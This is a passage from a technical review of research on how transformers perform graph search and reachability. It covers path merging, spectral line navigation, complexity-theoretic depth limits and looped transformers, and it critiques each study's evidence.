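About a quarter of the 12-step model's merges are not maximal. The researchers argue that training did not push it to do better, since it has more layers than its training graphs require. A model whose reach grows to 1, 2, 4, 7, 10 and 12 steps over the six layers scores just as well in training as one that reaches 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, but only the second would still work at lookahead 17. The gradual decline from 96 per cent at lookahead 14 to 53 per cent at 17 fits this account, because the reach would vary from graph to graph.

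But the share of maximal merges doesn't separate the models that work from those that don't. The 20-step model has a similar share, 69 to 86 per cent, and it succeeds at every lookahead because its training included them all. Within the 12-step model, the share is slightly higher at lookahead 17, where the model guesses, than at 12, where it is always right. The average covers every merge in the tree, including many that may not affect how far the search gets. It shows that the algorithm has the slack the explanation requires, but not that the sets fall short on the graphs where the model fails. Counting how many steps the relevant sets cover at lookahead 17 would test this more directly.

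Results from the random-graph model provide some support. At lookaheads of 5 or more, its merges were maximal only 15 to 34 per cent of the time, and its accuracy was 26 to 52 per cent.

### What counts as explained

The "explained" column is harder to reconcile with the model's accuracy. At lookahead 17, the method finds a complete series of merges in 87 per cent of inputs, but the model answers at chance. If the sets were too short to span the path, we would expect information from some nodes never to reach the last token, and those inputs would count as unexplained. The random-graph model shows the same mismatch at lookahead 5, where the method explains 88 per cent of inputs but the model answers 26 per cent correctly.

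One possible reason is that the definition requires information from every node on the path to reach the last token but does not require the pieces to connect. One set of nodes could grow from the start and another from the goal, and both could reach the last token without sharing a node. Every node on the path would then be accounted for, but the model still couldn't tell which branch leads to the goal. This would reconcile the score with the researchers' explanation, though they do not test this possibility.

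The score measures whether merging takes place along the right path, which is a weaker claim than saying that merging produces the answer. For the 20-step model the two go together, since nearly every input is both explained and answered correctly. The other two models' figures show that a high score alone would not have been enough to conclude this.

The untrained control is also weak. A network with random weights differs from a trained one in almost every respect, so the control shows only that the method doesn't find merges in noise. To test whether the method would also report merges in a network that had learned a different algorithm, Saparov and colleagues would have needed a model known to use one.

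The score also depends on three thresholds, and the researchers report results for one setting of them. A drop of 0.4 in the answer's score, with the other scores unchanged, reduces its odds against any other node by about a third. Stricter thresholds would mark fewer copies as important and might break some of the chains. Looser thresholds would mark more copies as important and could complete chains that contribute little to the answer. The untrained network scored zero at every lookahead above 1, so there seems to be some room to loosen the thresholds before false chains become common, but how much the 92 to 99 per cent would change is unknown.

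### Other rules running alongside

The researchers discard every copy that is neither a merge nor a copy from a node reachable from the start or goal, so a second rule working at the same time would not lower the score. They acknowledge that the models may use other algorithms or rules of thumb on some inputs. The 12-step model may do so at lookahead 1, where it was always right but the analysis explained only 76 per cent of inputs. At that lookahead the goal is right next to the start, so a model could answer by finding a single edge.

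Ye and colleagues found that their networks, which can triple their reach at each layer, combine a search algorithm with the cruder degree-counting shortcut. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found a similar mixture in a model that reads a list of edges.

Their model has six layers with one head each, like those of Saparov and colleagues, but unlike those it has a causal mask. They trained it on 150,000 binary trees of 16 nodes, with the root as the start and a leaf (a node with no outgoing edges) as the goal. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

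In the first layer, attention copies the first node of each edge into the token for the second, so that a single token holds the whole edge. A linear probe on that token could identify the edge almost perfectly after this layer and hardly at all before it. Attention in this layer also copies the goal into the last token of the prompt. In each later layer, the head at the last token attends to the edge that leads into the node most recently copied there, and copies in the node at the edge's other end. The search thus moves from the goal towards the root one edge per layer, for up to five edges.

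This works in a tree because each node has at most one incoming edge, so there is only one path up. In a general acyclic graph, a node may have several incoming edges, and a search that keeps only one node at a time could follow the wrong one. A path-merging model avoids this problem by keeping sets of nodes.

When the goal is more than five edges away, Brinkmann and colleagues' model also climbs from other nodes in the tree, storing the partial paths in spare prompt tokens and joining them at the last token. If that fails too, it uses a heuristic that identifies the current node's children and checks whether they are leaves. So this model also merges paths, but only to extend a search that otherwise advances one edge per layer.

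### A stricter test of the same kind of claim

Brinkmann and colleagues put their account through a test that Saparov and colleagues did not run. It is called causal scrubbing. If the head in layer 4 really does nothing except fetch the node three edges above the goal, then its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place, however much they differ elsewhere. The researchers swapped the outputs between such pairs of trees and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

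recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

Here L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_scrubbed the loss after the swap, and L_random the loss of a model that gives every answer the same probability. A value of 1 means the swap left the loss unchanged. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept nearly all of its performance, which confirmed the account for short paths. On longer paths, the account still fitted most of what the first four layers do, but it was incomplete because the heads in the last two layers behaved differently, and swapping their outputs made the model confidently wrong.

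Path merging could be tested with a similar experiment. If node 3's vector holds a set of reachable nodes and nothing else important, swapping in a vector from another graph where node 3 has the same set should not change the answer, while swapping in one with a different set should change it predictably. The computation-graph method changes one attention weight or one input feature at a time and never replaces a whole set. It gives good evidence about which tokens exchange information and on what basis, but weaker evidence that this information is a set of reachable nodes. If node 3's vector contains the number 5, it might record that node 5 is reachable, that node 5 leads to node 3, or only that node 5 is nearby.

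### How far the finding extends

One-hot codes and unrestricted attention both make path merging easier. One-hot codes give every node its own entry, so a vector can represent any set of nodes unambiguously. The learned codes of ordinary language models share a limited number of entries among many tokens, so large sets could become hard to tell apart. The causal mask is a more serious obstacle, because it prevents the set at an early token from growing through edges listed later.

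Saparov and colleagues also trained models with a causal mask and learned codes, and these had the same growing difficulty with larger graphs. But they applied the computation-graph method only to the simplified models, and similar learning curves don't imply the same algorithm. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) points out that Saparov and colleagues tested star graphs only on models without a causal mask, and that their main training graphs are closely related to star graphs. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* describes a partly similar process in causal models, where tokens combine layer by layer into the structure that the answer needs, but this pattern is looser than sets that double in reach.

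*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs that weights exist for a very similar algorithm. The construction also uses no causal mask. For each edge u→v in the prompt, it keeps a record of two sets, the nodes that u can reach and the nodes that v can reach. The first two layers read the edges and fill in the direct neighbours. Each layer after that doubles the reach of both sets, except the last, which picks a neighbour of the current node whose set contains the goal. To handle branching, each record reads from all the nodes in its sets at once and adds up their entries, and only whether an entry is above zero matters.

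With six layers, this construction looks 9 steps ahead, compared with 20 for the trained 20-step model. The construction has to be exact on every graph, while the trained model only has to be nearly always right on graphs of at most 41 nodes, and Ma and Sojoudi do not claim that their construction is the most efficient one. Their theorem is about which weights can exist, and their result about training covers a different case, a two-layer model that writes out a depth-first search one node at a time and whose first layer they fix in advance. The evidence on whether training reliably leads to path merging therefore still comes from the experiments of Saparov and colleagues, and nobody seems to have independently repeated their computation-graph analysis on newly trained models.

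## How does a two-layer model choose a shortest path?

With path merging, the number of layers limits how far a network can search, and two layers cover only two steps. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless trained two-layer transformers to write out shortest paths of up to nine edges. They propose that these networks place the graph's edges on a kind of map and, at each step, pick the edge closest to the goal on that map.

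### The task and the scores

There are about 12 million connected, undirected graphs with 3 to 10 nodes, counting graphs that differ only in node numbering as one. The researchers set aside a fifth of them for testing, so no test graph is a renumbered training graph. They drew about a million training questions and 500,000 test questions, spread as evenly as possible over path lengths and graph sizes. In the prompt, a marker token follows each edge. The networks have a causal mask, vectors of 512 entries and one to eight heads per layer.

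A network's score is the total probability it gives to all the correct shortest paths when sampling at a temperature of 0.7. The reported accuracy is 99.42 per cent. Networks did well with every number of heads tested, and better with more heads. Most failures came on questions with many paths only slightly longer than the shortest.

Longer paths were not consistently harder, probably because the graphs are so small. A shortest path of nine edges uses all ten nodes, so the graph is a single line with no choice of route. No question on ten nodes requires more than four steps of lookahead, as Saparov and colleagues measure it, and the hardest questions have paths of four or five edges. The lowest scores came from the one-head network on paths of five edges. The test covers only the graph sizes seen in training. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* reports that models trained on shortest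 paths transfer well to new maps but consistently fail on longer problems.

Cohen and colleagues state that one-layer networks cannot learn the task, but show no results for them. These networks probably fail because looking up an edge in a list takes two heads in successive layers, as in an induction circuit. Ma and Sojoudi prove a related result for directed graphs, that a single layer can find the one edge leaving a given node only if its size (heads × vector entries × bits per entry) grows in proportion to the number of edges. Two layers can carry out a whole depth-first search with a size that grows only slightly faster than the number of nodes. With at most 45 edges per graph and 512 entries per vector, the one-layer size limit would hardly matter, so the failure probably has more to do with what training can find.

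### A map of the edges

The map comes from the line graph, which has one node for each edge of the original graph and joins two nodes if their original edges share an endpoint. The path 1–2–3–4 has three edges, so its line graph is a row of three nodes, labelled 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. The outer two have one neighbour each and the middle one has two.

The normalised Laplacian is a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) for each pair of neighbouring edges i and j, where dᵢ is the number of neighbours of edge i. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every edge, and multiplying the eigenvector by the matrix scales all those numbers by the eigenvalue.

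```
        Laplacian                     eigenvectors
        1–2    2–3    3–4             1–2    2–3    3–4
1–2     1     -0.71   0       0:      0.50   0.71   0.50
2–3    -0.71   1     -0.71    1:      0.71   0     -0.71
3–4     0     -0.71   1       2:      0.50  -0.71   0.50
```

The eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 puts the edges in their correct order along a line. Steinerberger (2020), in *A Spectral Approach to the Shortest Path Problem*, uses an identity that explains why. For the plain Laplacian L, which has the neighbour counts on its diagonal and −1 for each pair of neighbours,

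f · Lf = Σ (f(i) − f(j))²,

where the sum runs over all neighbouring pairs. If f is an eigenvector of length 1, the left side equals its eigenvalue. A low eigenvalue therefore means that neighbours have similar values. The normalised version has the same property once each value is divided by √d.

The lowest eigenvalue is always 0, and its eigenvector becomes constant after that division, so it contains no information about position. The map's coordinates come from the eigenvector of the next eigenvalue, called the Fiedler vector, or from several of the eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues after 0. *A Graph Laplacian Eigenvector-based Pre-training Method for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that reversing all the signs of an eigenvector gives an equally valid one. A comparison with a trained network therefore has to use distances between edges instead of the coordinates.

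### What the trained networks show

Cohen and colleagues took the vector at each edge's marker after layer 1 and reduced it to its principal components, the few directions along which the vectors vary most. They did this 100 times per graph, shuffling the edges and renumbering the nodes each time, and averaged the distance between each pair of edges over the 100 runs. They compared these averages with the distances on the line-graph map for 10,000 test graphs.

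| Heads | Best cosine similarity | Principal components | Eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 20 | 7 |

For the four-head network, the raw distances on 100 graphs had a correlation of 0.92. The eight-head network, which solves the task best, matches the map least well.

Because of the causal mask, the marker of the first edge in the list can't contain anything about later edges, so the layout in any single prompt is incomplete. The researchers acknowledge this and average over shuffles to get around it. But the network has to answer from one prompt, and the averaged match doesn't show how good its layout is there.

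The heads identified from attention maps are in layer 2. Current-node heads attend to the markers of edges at the node the path has reached, and target-node heads attend to the markers of edges at the goal. The table shows average attention at the start of paths with at least three edges, scaled so that the largest weight in each sample is 1.

| Heads per layer | Current-node head: its edges | Other edges | Target-node head: its edges | Other edges |
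|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.01 |

The layer-2 heads split the two jobs clearly in networks with four or eight heads, and less clearly with two. The one-head network also learned the task, so its single layer-2 head must somehow do both jobs.

### Spectral Line Navigation

From these observations, Cohen and colleagues wrote a path-finding algorithm that runs without any neural network:

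1. Build the line graph and give each edge k coordinates, taken from the k lowest eigenvectors after the one with eigenvalue 0.
2. Collect the edges at the current node and the edges at the goal.
3. Measure the distance between every edge in one group and every edge in the other.
4. Find the closest pair, move along its current-node edge to the other end, and repeat from step 2 until reaching the goal.

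Without its arrows, the example graph with edges 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 1→5 and 5→6 becomes a single line, 4–3–2–1–5–6. Its edges have these coordinates:

| Edge | Fiedler vector | Next eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2–3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1–2 | 0 | −0.71 |
| 1–5 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5–6 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose the path starts at node 1 and the goal is node 4, whose only edge is 3–4. With k = 1, edge 1–2 is 0.5 away from 3–4 and edge 1–5 is 1.0 away, so the algorithm moves to node 2 and then to node 3. There, edges 2–3 and 3–4 have the same coordinate, so the algorithm could either finish or turn back. The tie arises because the normalised Laplacian scales each value by √d. Steinerberger warns that a path-finding method has to divide this factor out. Doing so breaks the tie, giving 0.50 and 0.35, but the published description of Spectral Line Navigation doesn't include this step.

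With k = 2, the first move is wrong. The second eigenvector is high at both ends of the line and low in the middle, which bends the line into a horseshoe. Edge 1–5 is 1.12 away from edge 3–4, while edge 1–2 is 1.31 away, so the algorithm goes to node 5 and then alternates between nodes 6 and 5 forever. The first move is also wrong with k = 3, and k = 4 gives a tie.

### How the 99.32 per cent came about

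Spectral Line Navigation found a shortest path for 99.32 per cent of the test set, almost the same as the network's 99.42. However, Cohen and colleagues say that the Fiedler vector alone was enough for roughly 80 per cent of graphs and that they "needed to increase the number k" for the others. Their appendix plots how often each k, from 1 up to the number of edges, was needed. This implies that they raised k for each graph until the path was correct, which requires knowing the correct answer.

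The 99.32 per cent is therefore the share of test questions that at least one value of k solves, which makes it an upper limit on the accuracy of any rule for choosing k. The only figure for a fixed k is 80 per cent, for k = 1. Trying many values also gives the algorithm many chances to succeed by luck, since a node in a ten-node graph has at most nine neighbours.

Large values of k aren't really a map at all. If every eigenvector except the one with eigenvalue 0 serves as a coordinate, the distance between two different edges i and j is given by

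distance² = 2 − (√dᵢ − √dⱼ)² / Σd,

where Σd is the sum of all the neighbour counts in the line graph. The distance then depends only on how many neighbours the two edges have, and not on how far apart they are.

The general idea of walking greedily over a spectral map has some support. Steinerberger's algorithm uses nodes instead of edges and fixes the goal's value at 0. He proved that it always reaches the goal and that it finds the shortest path on trees. Spectral Line Navigation isn't guaranteed to reach the goal, as the example shows. On one graph, Steinerberger's algorithm took 22 steps between two nodes that are 17 apart, though its paths there were only 0.08 steps too long on average. Yancey and Yancey (2020), in *Remarks on the Spectral Approach to Finding Short Paths*, constructed graphs on which its paths between nearby nodes become arbitrarily long. Their result doesn't apply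 directly to the edge version, but it shows that closeness on a spectral map can be a poor guide to distance on large graphs.

### The hidden-size test

Cohen and colleagues also predicted from their account that a network needs more vector entries than there are edges, because the Laplacian of the line graph has a row for each edge. A ten-node graph can have up to 45 edges, so the network would need more than 45 entries. Four-head networks with 64 entries or more learned the task, and one with 32 did not. The 32-entry network learned when they limited training graphs to 15 or 25 edges, but not when the limit was 35.

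The results matched the prediction, but the reasoning behind it is doubtful. An edge's vector needs to hold only its own coordinates, and the trained networks matched the map best with four coordinates. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) treats a few such eigenvectors as a compact summary of a graph's overall structure that loses local details, such as the number of edges at each node.

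The numbers of graphs also don't fit a strict limit. Only about 27,000 of the roughly 12 million graphs have more than 32 edges, so a network with 32 entries should have room for more than 99 per cent of them, yet its loss stayed high. Graphs with 26 to 32 edges, about a fifth of the total, account for almost all of the change between the limits of 25 and 35, but they should have fitted too.

Several other accounts would also put the threshold between 32 and 64. Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer depth-first search uses four blocks with one entry per node, or 40 entries for ten nodes, plus a code for position. That count doesn't depend on the number of edges, so it can't explain the effect of the edge limits. But wider networks also learned faster, so a narrow network may have been too slow to learn the denser graphs.

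### What an intervention would have to show

In the workshop version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues call the learned algorithm "completely interpretable". Their evidence is that distances match on average, that attention falls on the relevant edges, and that a similar algorithm can score about as well. Unlike Saparov and colleagues, they did not alter the inside of a trained network to test whether its answers would change accordingly.

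A much simpler code could produce part of the match. All edge markers enter layer 1 as the same vector, and the rotary position code tells a head only how far back a token is. A marker therefore can't pick out the earlier edges that share a node with its own edge. It can copy the two node names just before it and a blurred record of nodes further back. If it copies only the names, and the names are orthogonal unit vectors, then edges that share a node are √2 apart and all other pairs are 2 apart. On the path 1–2–3–4, these distances correlate perfectly with the distances along the Fiedler vector. The agreement would be weaker on larger graphs, where the spectral map has many different distances, but the researchers report no baseline to show by how much.

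It would also be surprising for one layer to compute eigenvectors. *In-Context Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) constructs a transformer that uses a stack of layers to compute them.

Another gap concerns layer 2. Step 3 of the algorithm compares each edge at the current node with each edge at the goal. The heads that attend to current-node edges and the heads that attend to goal edges run in parallel, so neither kind can use the other's output, and each head returns a blend of the edges it attends to. The feed-forward part would have to find the closest pair from these blends, and nobody has shown that it does. The current-node heads also give less weight to the edge that the path has just used, which would help the model avoid turning back but is not part of Spectral Line Navigation.

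A researcher could use the example graph, with start 1 and goal 4, to test whether the network chooses by distance on the map. After layer 1, they would shift the vector at the marker of edge 1–5 along the leading principal components until it lies closer to 3–4 than 1–2 does. If the network chooses by distance, its answer should change from 2 to 5. A shift of the same size in a random direction should leave the answer at 2. In a network with eight heads, a test that removes the current-node or target-node heads would have to remove all of them together, because the researchers found duplicates of both kinds.

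An easier test would compare the network's errors with those of Spectral Line Navigation, without examining the network's internals. With k fixed in advance, Spectral Line Navigation gets some questions wrong, and a network that uses the same method should tend to make the same wrong moves on them. The researchers don't report whether the errors overlap.

### Why distance here and merging there

Greedy navigation trusts an estimate of how far each edge is from the goal, while path merging makes the choice certain if its sets of reachable nodes are complete. The two sets of experiments differ in almost every respect that might lead a network to one or the other:

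| | Cohen and colleagues | Saparov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | undirected, connected | directed, acyclic |
| Largest graph | 10 nodes | 41 nodes |
| Answer | whole shortest path | next node on any path |
| Largest lookahead | 4 | 20 |
| Layers | 2 | 6 |
| Attention | earlier tokens only | all tokens |
| Training examples | about 1 million | 883 million |

The task may matter most for how the model chooses a path. In a connected undirected graph, the complete set of reachable nodes is the same for every neighbour of the current node, so the network can't use these sets to choose between neighbours and needs some measure of distance. In a directed graph, a node can lie close to the goal and still have no path to it, so a map that ignores edge direction would mislead the network.

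Depth also limits how far ahead a network can look. In the constructions of Ma and Sojoudi, a network with L layers looks 1 + 2^(L−3) steps ahead, for L of 3 or more. Looking four steps ahead would take five layers, so a two-layer network would benefit from a simpler method, and on ten nodes a rough estimate of distance is nearly always good enough. The one-layer networks of Khona and colleagues also used distance to choose a path, with node vectors learned for a memorized graph. Those vectors can be learned over thousands of training steps, while a network that reads a new graph in each prompt has to compute the graph's layout in a single pass.

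## How far can a transformer of a given depth search?

The two-layer networks of Cohen and colleagues found shortest paths on graphs of at most ten nodes, and the six-layer networks of Saparov and colleagues handled lookaheads of up to 20. Those experiments don't show how many layers a search needs in general. Theorists have proved that some depths are too small and have constructed networks for which a given depth is enough.

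### Why a fixed depth should fail on large graphs

The standard argument compares transformers with circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems such circuits can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input size and the length of the longest chain of gates stays fixed. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that this remains true even if the length of the transformer's vectors grows polynomially with the input size.

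Reachability in directed graphs appears to be beyond TC⁰. It is one of the hardest problems in NL, the class of problems that a machine able to guess can solve with very little memory, so a TC⁰ circuit for it would put all of NL inside TC⁰. That would contradict the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class contained in NL. Complexity theorists widely believe the conjecture, but the papers here all treat it as unproved. Even if it is true, it implies only that any fixed depth fails on large enough graphs. It doesn't give the size at which this happens, so it doesn't rule out a perfect six-layer network for graphs of 41 nodes.

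Fixed depth still limits a transformer that writes a few tokens of reasoning before it answers. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) study the task of deciding which of two nodes is connected to a third. They show that on large graphs, a fixed-depth transformer that first writes a constant number of tokens can't guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss, even by majority vote over polynomially many attempts. The result assumes that TC⁰ does not contain L, the class of problems a deterministic algorithm can solve with logarithmic memory.

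Another conjecture is that a group of computers, each holding a small part of a graph of N nodes, needs a number of rounds of messages proportional to log N to tell whether the graph is one ring or two rings of half the size. Every node has two neighbours in both cases, so small neighbourhoods look the same. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that such a group can simulate a transformer using a fixed number of rounds for each layer. If the conjecture holds, a transformer needs a depth proportional to log D to decide connectivity on graphs of diameter up to D.

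The result applies only when the vector length times the number of heads is well below D. Without this limit, a single token could collect the whole graph, and a powerful enough feed-forward part could then do the search. In these experiments, most of the networks that read a graph from the prompt have vectors long enough to hold an entry for every node, so the result doesn't cover them.

### A lower bound that needs no conjecture

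*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit for networks in which each attention head reads exactly one token. The proof encodes a different problem in a graph, that of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s.

One way to do this is to give each place in the string two nodes, E for an even number of 1s so far and O for an odd number. A 0 adds edges from E to E and from O to O, and a 1 adds edges from E to O and from O to E. The string 101 becomes the edges E0→O1, O0→E1, E1→E2, O1→O2, E2→O3 and O2→E3. From E0 the path runs through O1 and O2 to E3, so the number of 1s is even. Changing any one bit changes two edges and reverses the answer.

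If the number of layers and heads is fixed, some of the bits can be set so that every internal value depends on only a few of the rest. Setting the few that the output depends on then determines the output, while many bits remain free. But flipping any free bit should reverse the answer, so the network must be wrong on some string. The theorem also covers networks that write out their reasoning, unless the length of the reasoning grows at least in proportion to the length of the input.

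The proof doesn't carry over to ordinary attention, because a softmax head can count by averaging over many tokens, and these particular graphs are easy for TC⁰ circuits. Amiri and colleagues also acknowledge that their bound applies to the worst case, not to average graphs. The result still suggests that learning may be difficult. When a single change to the input so often reverses the answer, a network has to rely on finely tuned weights, and earlier work that they cite found that training rarely reaches such weights on long inputs.

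### Depth that grows with the logarithm of graph size

A modest increase in depth removes the obstacle. Sanford and colleagues also prove that a transformer can imitate the group of computers, which is the converse of their simulation result. A known method lets the computers find the connected pieces of a graph in about log D rounds, so a transformer can find them with depth proportional to log D and vectors much shorter than the input. The proof leaves the constants unspecified, so it doesn't give a layer count for a particular graph.

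Merrill and Sabharwal do give one. Their network keeps a table B with a true or false entry for every pair of nodes, which begins as the adjacency matrix with each node also reaching itself. It then repeats two steps:

C(i, k, j) = B(i, k) and B(k, j)

new B(i, j) = C(i, k, j) for some k

If B covers paths of up to 4 steps, the new B covers paths of up to 8, because node k can be the halfway point. Each step takes one layer. The network spends 17 layers on preparation, mostly working out which token stands for which pair or triple of nodes, and one at the end to look up the answer. For n nodes the total is

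layers = 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Turned around, and with an allowance for the rounding, this says that d layers are enough for any graph with up to 2^((d − 20)/2) nodes. A 30-layer transformer can therefore handle 2⁵ = 32 nodes, and a 40-layer one 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The allowance costs a factor of two here, since the exact formula gives 64 nodes for 30 layers and 2,048 for 40.

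The construction needs a practical number of layers but an impractically long prompt, because it uses n³ blank tokens to hold the table C. That is 32,768 tokens for 32 nodes and more than a billion for 1,024. The construction shows that depth need not be the bottleneck, but it does not suggest that a 40-layer language model can search graphs of this size.

Training experiments on simpler tasks are consistent with the required depth growing logarithmically with path length. Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks of 6 to 24 layers to multiply out a sequence of permutations of five objects. Tracking one object through the sequence is equivalent to following a path through a layered graph with five nodes in each layer. The sequence length that the networks could handle doubled with every 4.8 extra layers. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven permutations to that length.

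Sanford and colleagues trained networks to follow pointers in a string. From the last letter, the network finds the previous occurrence of the same letter, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this k times. Four layers were enough for 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16. Their proof shows that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops, so five layers could handle 15. The trained networks doubled their range with each added layer but didn't reach the full range the formula allows. Each pointer in this task leads to only one place, so the network never has to keep track of several branches.

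### Reach that triples at every layer

For undirected graphs, Ye and colleagues worked out an exact limit. Their simplified network has one token per node and no softmax, feed-forward part or causal mask. Where an ordinary layer adds its result to the residual stream, each layer here appends its result as new entries, so the vectors double in length at every layer and earlier results stay intact. Write h for the matrix with one row per token. A layer computes

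h → [ h , (1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) h ],

where W is the layer's weight matrix and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. At the start, h contains the identity matrix and the adjacency matrix A, with 1s on the diagonal.

Let W be the identity matrix and suppose that h contains the power Aᵐ. The attention scores h hᵀ then contain Aᵐ · Aᵐ = A²ᵐ, because A is symmetric in an undirected graph. Multiplying by h gives A³ᵐ. Each layer therefore triples the power, from A to A³, A⁹ and A²⁷, and a pair has a positive entry in A²⁷ exactly when its distance is at most 27. No entry is negative, so nothing cancels, and summing the blocks at the end gives the right answer after L layers for every graph of diameter up to 3ᴸ.

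On a chain of ten nodes, after one layer every node holds the set of nodes within 3 steps of it. Node 1 has {1, 2, 3, 4} and node 7 has {4, …, 10}. Because the sets share node 4, node 1 attends to node 7 in the second layer and copies its set, which includes node 10, nine steps from node 1. Node 1's query covers the first three of those steps, node 7's key the next three and node 7's value the last three.

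Ye and colleagues prove that no choice of non-negative weights does better, because for any such weights there is a graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1 on which the network makes a mistake. If some layer gives a positive score to two unconnected nodes on some graph, only a small part of that graph causes the mistake. One can keep that part and add a separate chain to bring the diameter to 3ᴸ + 1, and the false connection remains. If no layer ever makes such a mistake, information can spread at most 3ᴸ steps, and the network misses a pair one step farther apart. The proof requires enough spare nodes to build the chain, and 23 suffice for two layers and 65 for three. The theorem doesn't cover negative weights, which might let a later layer cancel an earlier mistake.

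Trained networks showed the limit even without the restriction on weights. On random graphs of 24 nodes, a two-layer network was more than 99 per cent accurate on pairs up to 9 steps apart and unreliable beyond that. On graphs of 64 nodes, the threshold for a three-layer network was 27 steps. A two-layer transformer with a normal residual stream and feed-forward parts also reached 9 steps, though it too used ReLU scores in place of softmax. The capacity is what the best weights can achieve, and a trained network may still fall short of it if its training graphs favor counting edges.

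### Why tripling here and doubling in path merging

The networks of Saparov and colleagues enlarge sets of nodes in much the same way, but at best they double their reach because the edges are directed. In an undirected graph, a node's set extends m steps both ways, so two nodes' sets can overlap when the nodes are up to 2m steps apart. Copying the other set then extends the reach to 3m. In a directed chain, each set extends only forwards. Node 1's set can overlap with a later node's set only if it already contains that node, which is at most m steps away, so copying extends the reach to at most 2m.

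Using the undirected rule on a directed graph would also produce errors. With edges 1→3 and 2→3, the forward sets of nodes 1 and 2 overlap at node 3, but neither node can reach the other. A directed network could triple its reach if every token kept both a forward and a backward set. If the forward set of one node overlaps the backward set of another, there is a path from the first node to the second. The analysis of path merging gives no evidence that the trained networks learned this method.

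Ma and Sojoudi's November 2026 construction for directed graphs also doubles its search distance with each layer used for search. Of its k layers, the first two read the edges and the last chooses the next node, which leaves k − 3 for doubling. Its horizon is therefore 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, where the 1 is the step from the current node to its neighbour. This horizon counts the distance to the goal, whereas the lookahead of Saparov and colleagues can be shorter than the path. If the goal is beyond this horizon, the network uses ordinary depth-first search, trying a branch and backing up when it fails.

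When the goal is within the horizon, the network may still not take the shortest path. It records only whether the goal is within range of each neighbour, and it moves to the lowest-numbered unvisited neighbour that is within range. With five layers, the horizon is 5 steps. If neighbour 2 is four steps from the goal and neighbour 5 is one step away, both are within range, and the network moves to neighbour 2.

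The table compares how many steps each method covers, assuming that it works perfectly.

| Layers | Matrix powers, undirected | Path merging at its best | Bounded look-ahead | General construction of Merrill and Sabharwal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 4 | 2 | none |
| 6 | 729 | 32 | 9 | none |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | 524,288 | 131,073 | 2 |

The network in the last column is so far behind because its task is harder. Its single set of weights has to work for graphs of every size, and each token in its tables holds only one true or false value, so doubling takes two layers. The trained networks store a whole set of nodes in one vector and can enlarge the set in one layer, but their vectors have to grow with the graph. Their prompts also have a fixed format, so they can learn what each position means, while the network in the last column uses 17 layers to work this out. The trained networks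 also don't have to be correct on every graph.

### Running one block of layers many times

In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the two layers that do the doubling have the same weights each time. A transformer that runs one block of layers repeatedly is called a looped transformer. Its size doesn't fix its depth, so one could train it with a few loops on easy graphs and run it with more loops on hard ones.

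Yang, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (October 2026), on the task of deciding whether each pair of nodes in an undirected graph is connected. Their block applies a single attention step, with no softmax, residual stream or feed-forward part, and then scales each row to sum to 1. The starting matrix P spreads each node's weight over itself and its neighbours. Each loop cubes the current matrix, so T loops cover 3ᵀ steps in the graph, the same tripling as before.

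They prove that if the training graphs favour no particular node numbers, training on unlimited data settles on a rule with a single adjustable number γ:

H_T = E + γ^((3ᵀ − 1)/2) · (P^(3ᵀ) − E)

H_T is the output after T loops, and E is a matrix with 1/N in every cell, as if all N nodes were connected. With γ = 1, the block computes pure powers of P. Training usually leaves γ slightly below 1 because weight has not yet spread evenly within each connected piece of the graph after K training loops, and shrinking the second term lowers the loss from this error.

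A small bias of this kind grows quickly with further loops. If the factor in front of the second term is 0.99 after three loops, it falls to 0.75 after six, 0.43 after seven and 0.08 after eight. The uniform matrix E then dominates, and the network predicts connections between separate pieces. The useful number of test loops therefore has a lower limit, set by how far information must spread, and an upper limit, set by the bias learned in training.

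In one experiment, the researchers trained a block with three loops on graphs made of eight separate 4-node paths, then tested it with different numbers of loops on two separate 16-node paths. Its answer was perfect with six loops. With too few, it missed connections, and with too many, it reported connections that didn't exist. Distance alone would call for only three loops, which reach 27 steps, more than the 15 edges in each path. But the network reports a connection only if the pair's score is more than half as large as the two nodes' scores with themselves, so weight has to spread fairly evenly along the path. By the researchers' formula, a 16-node path needs at least six loops.

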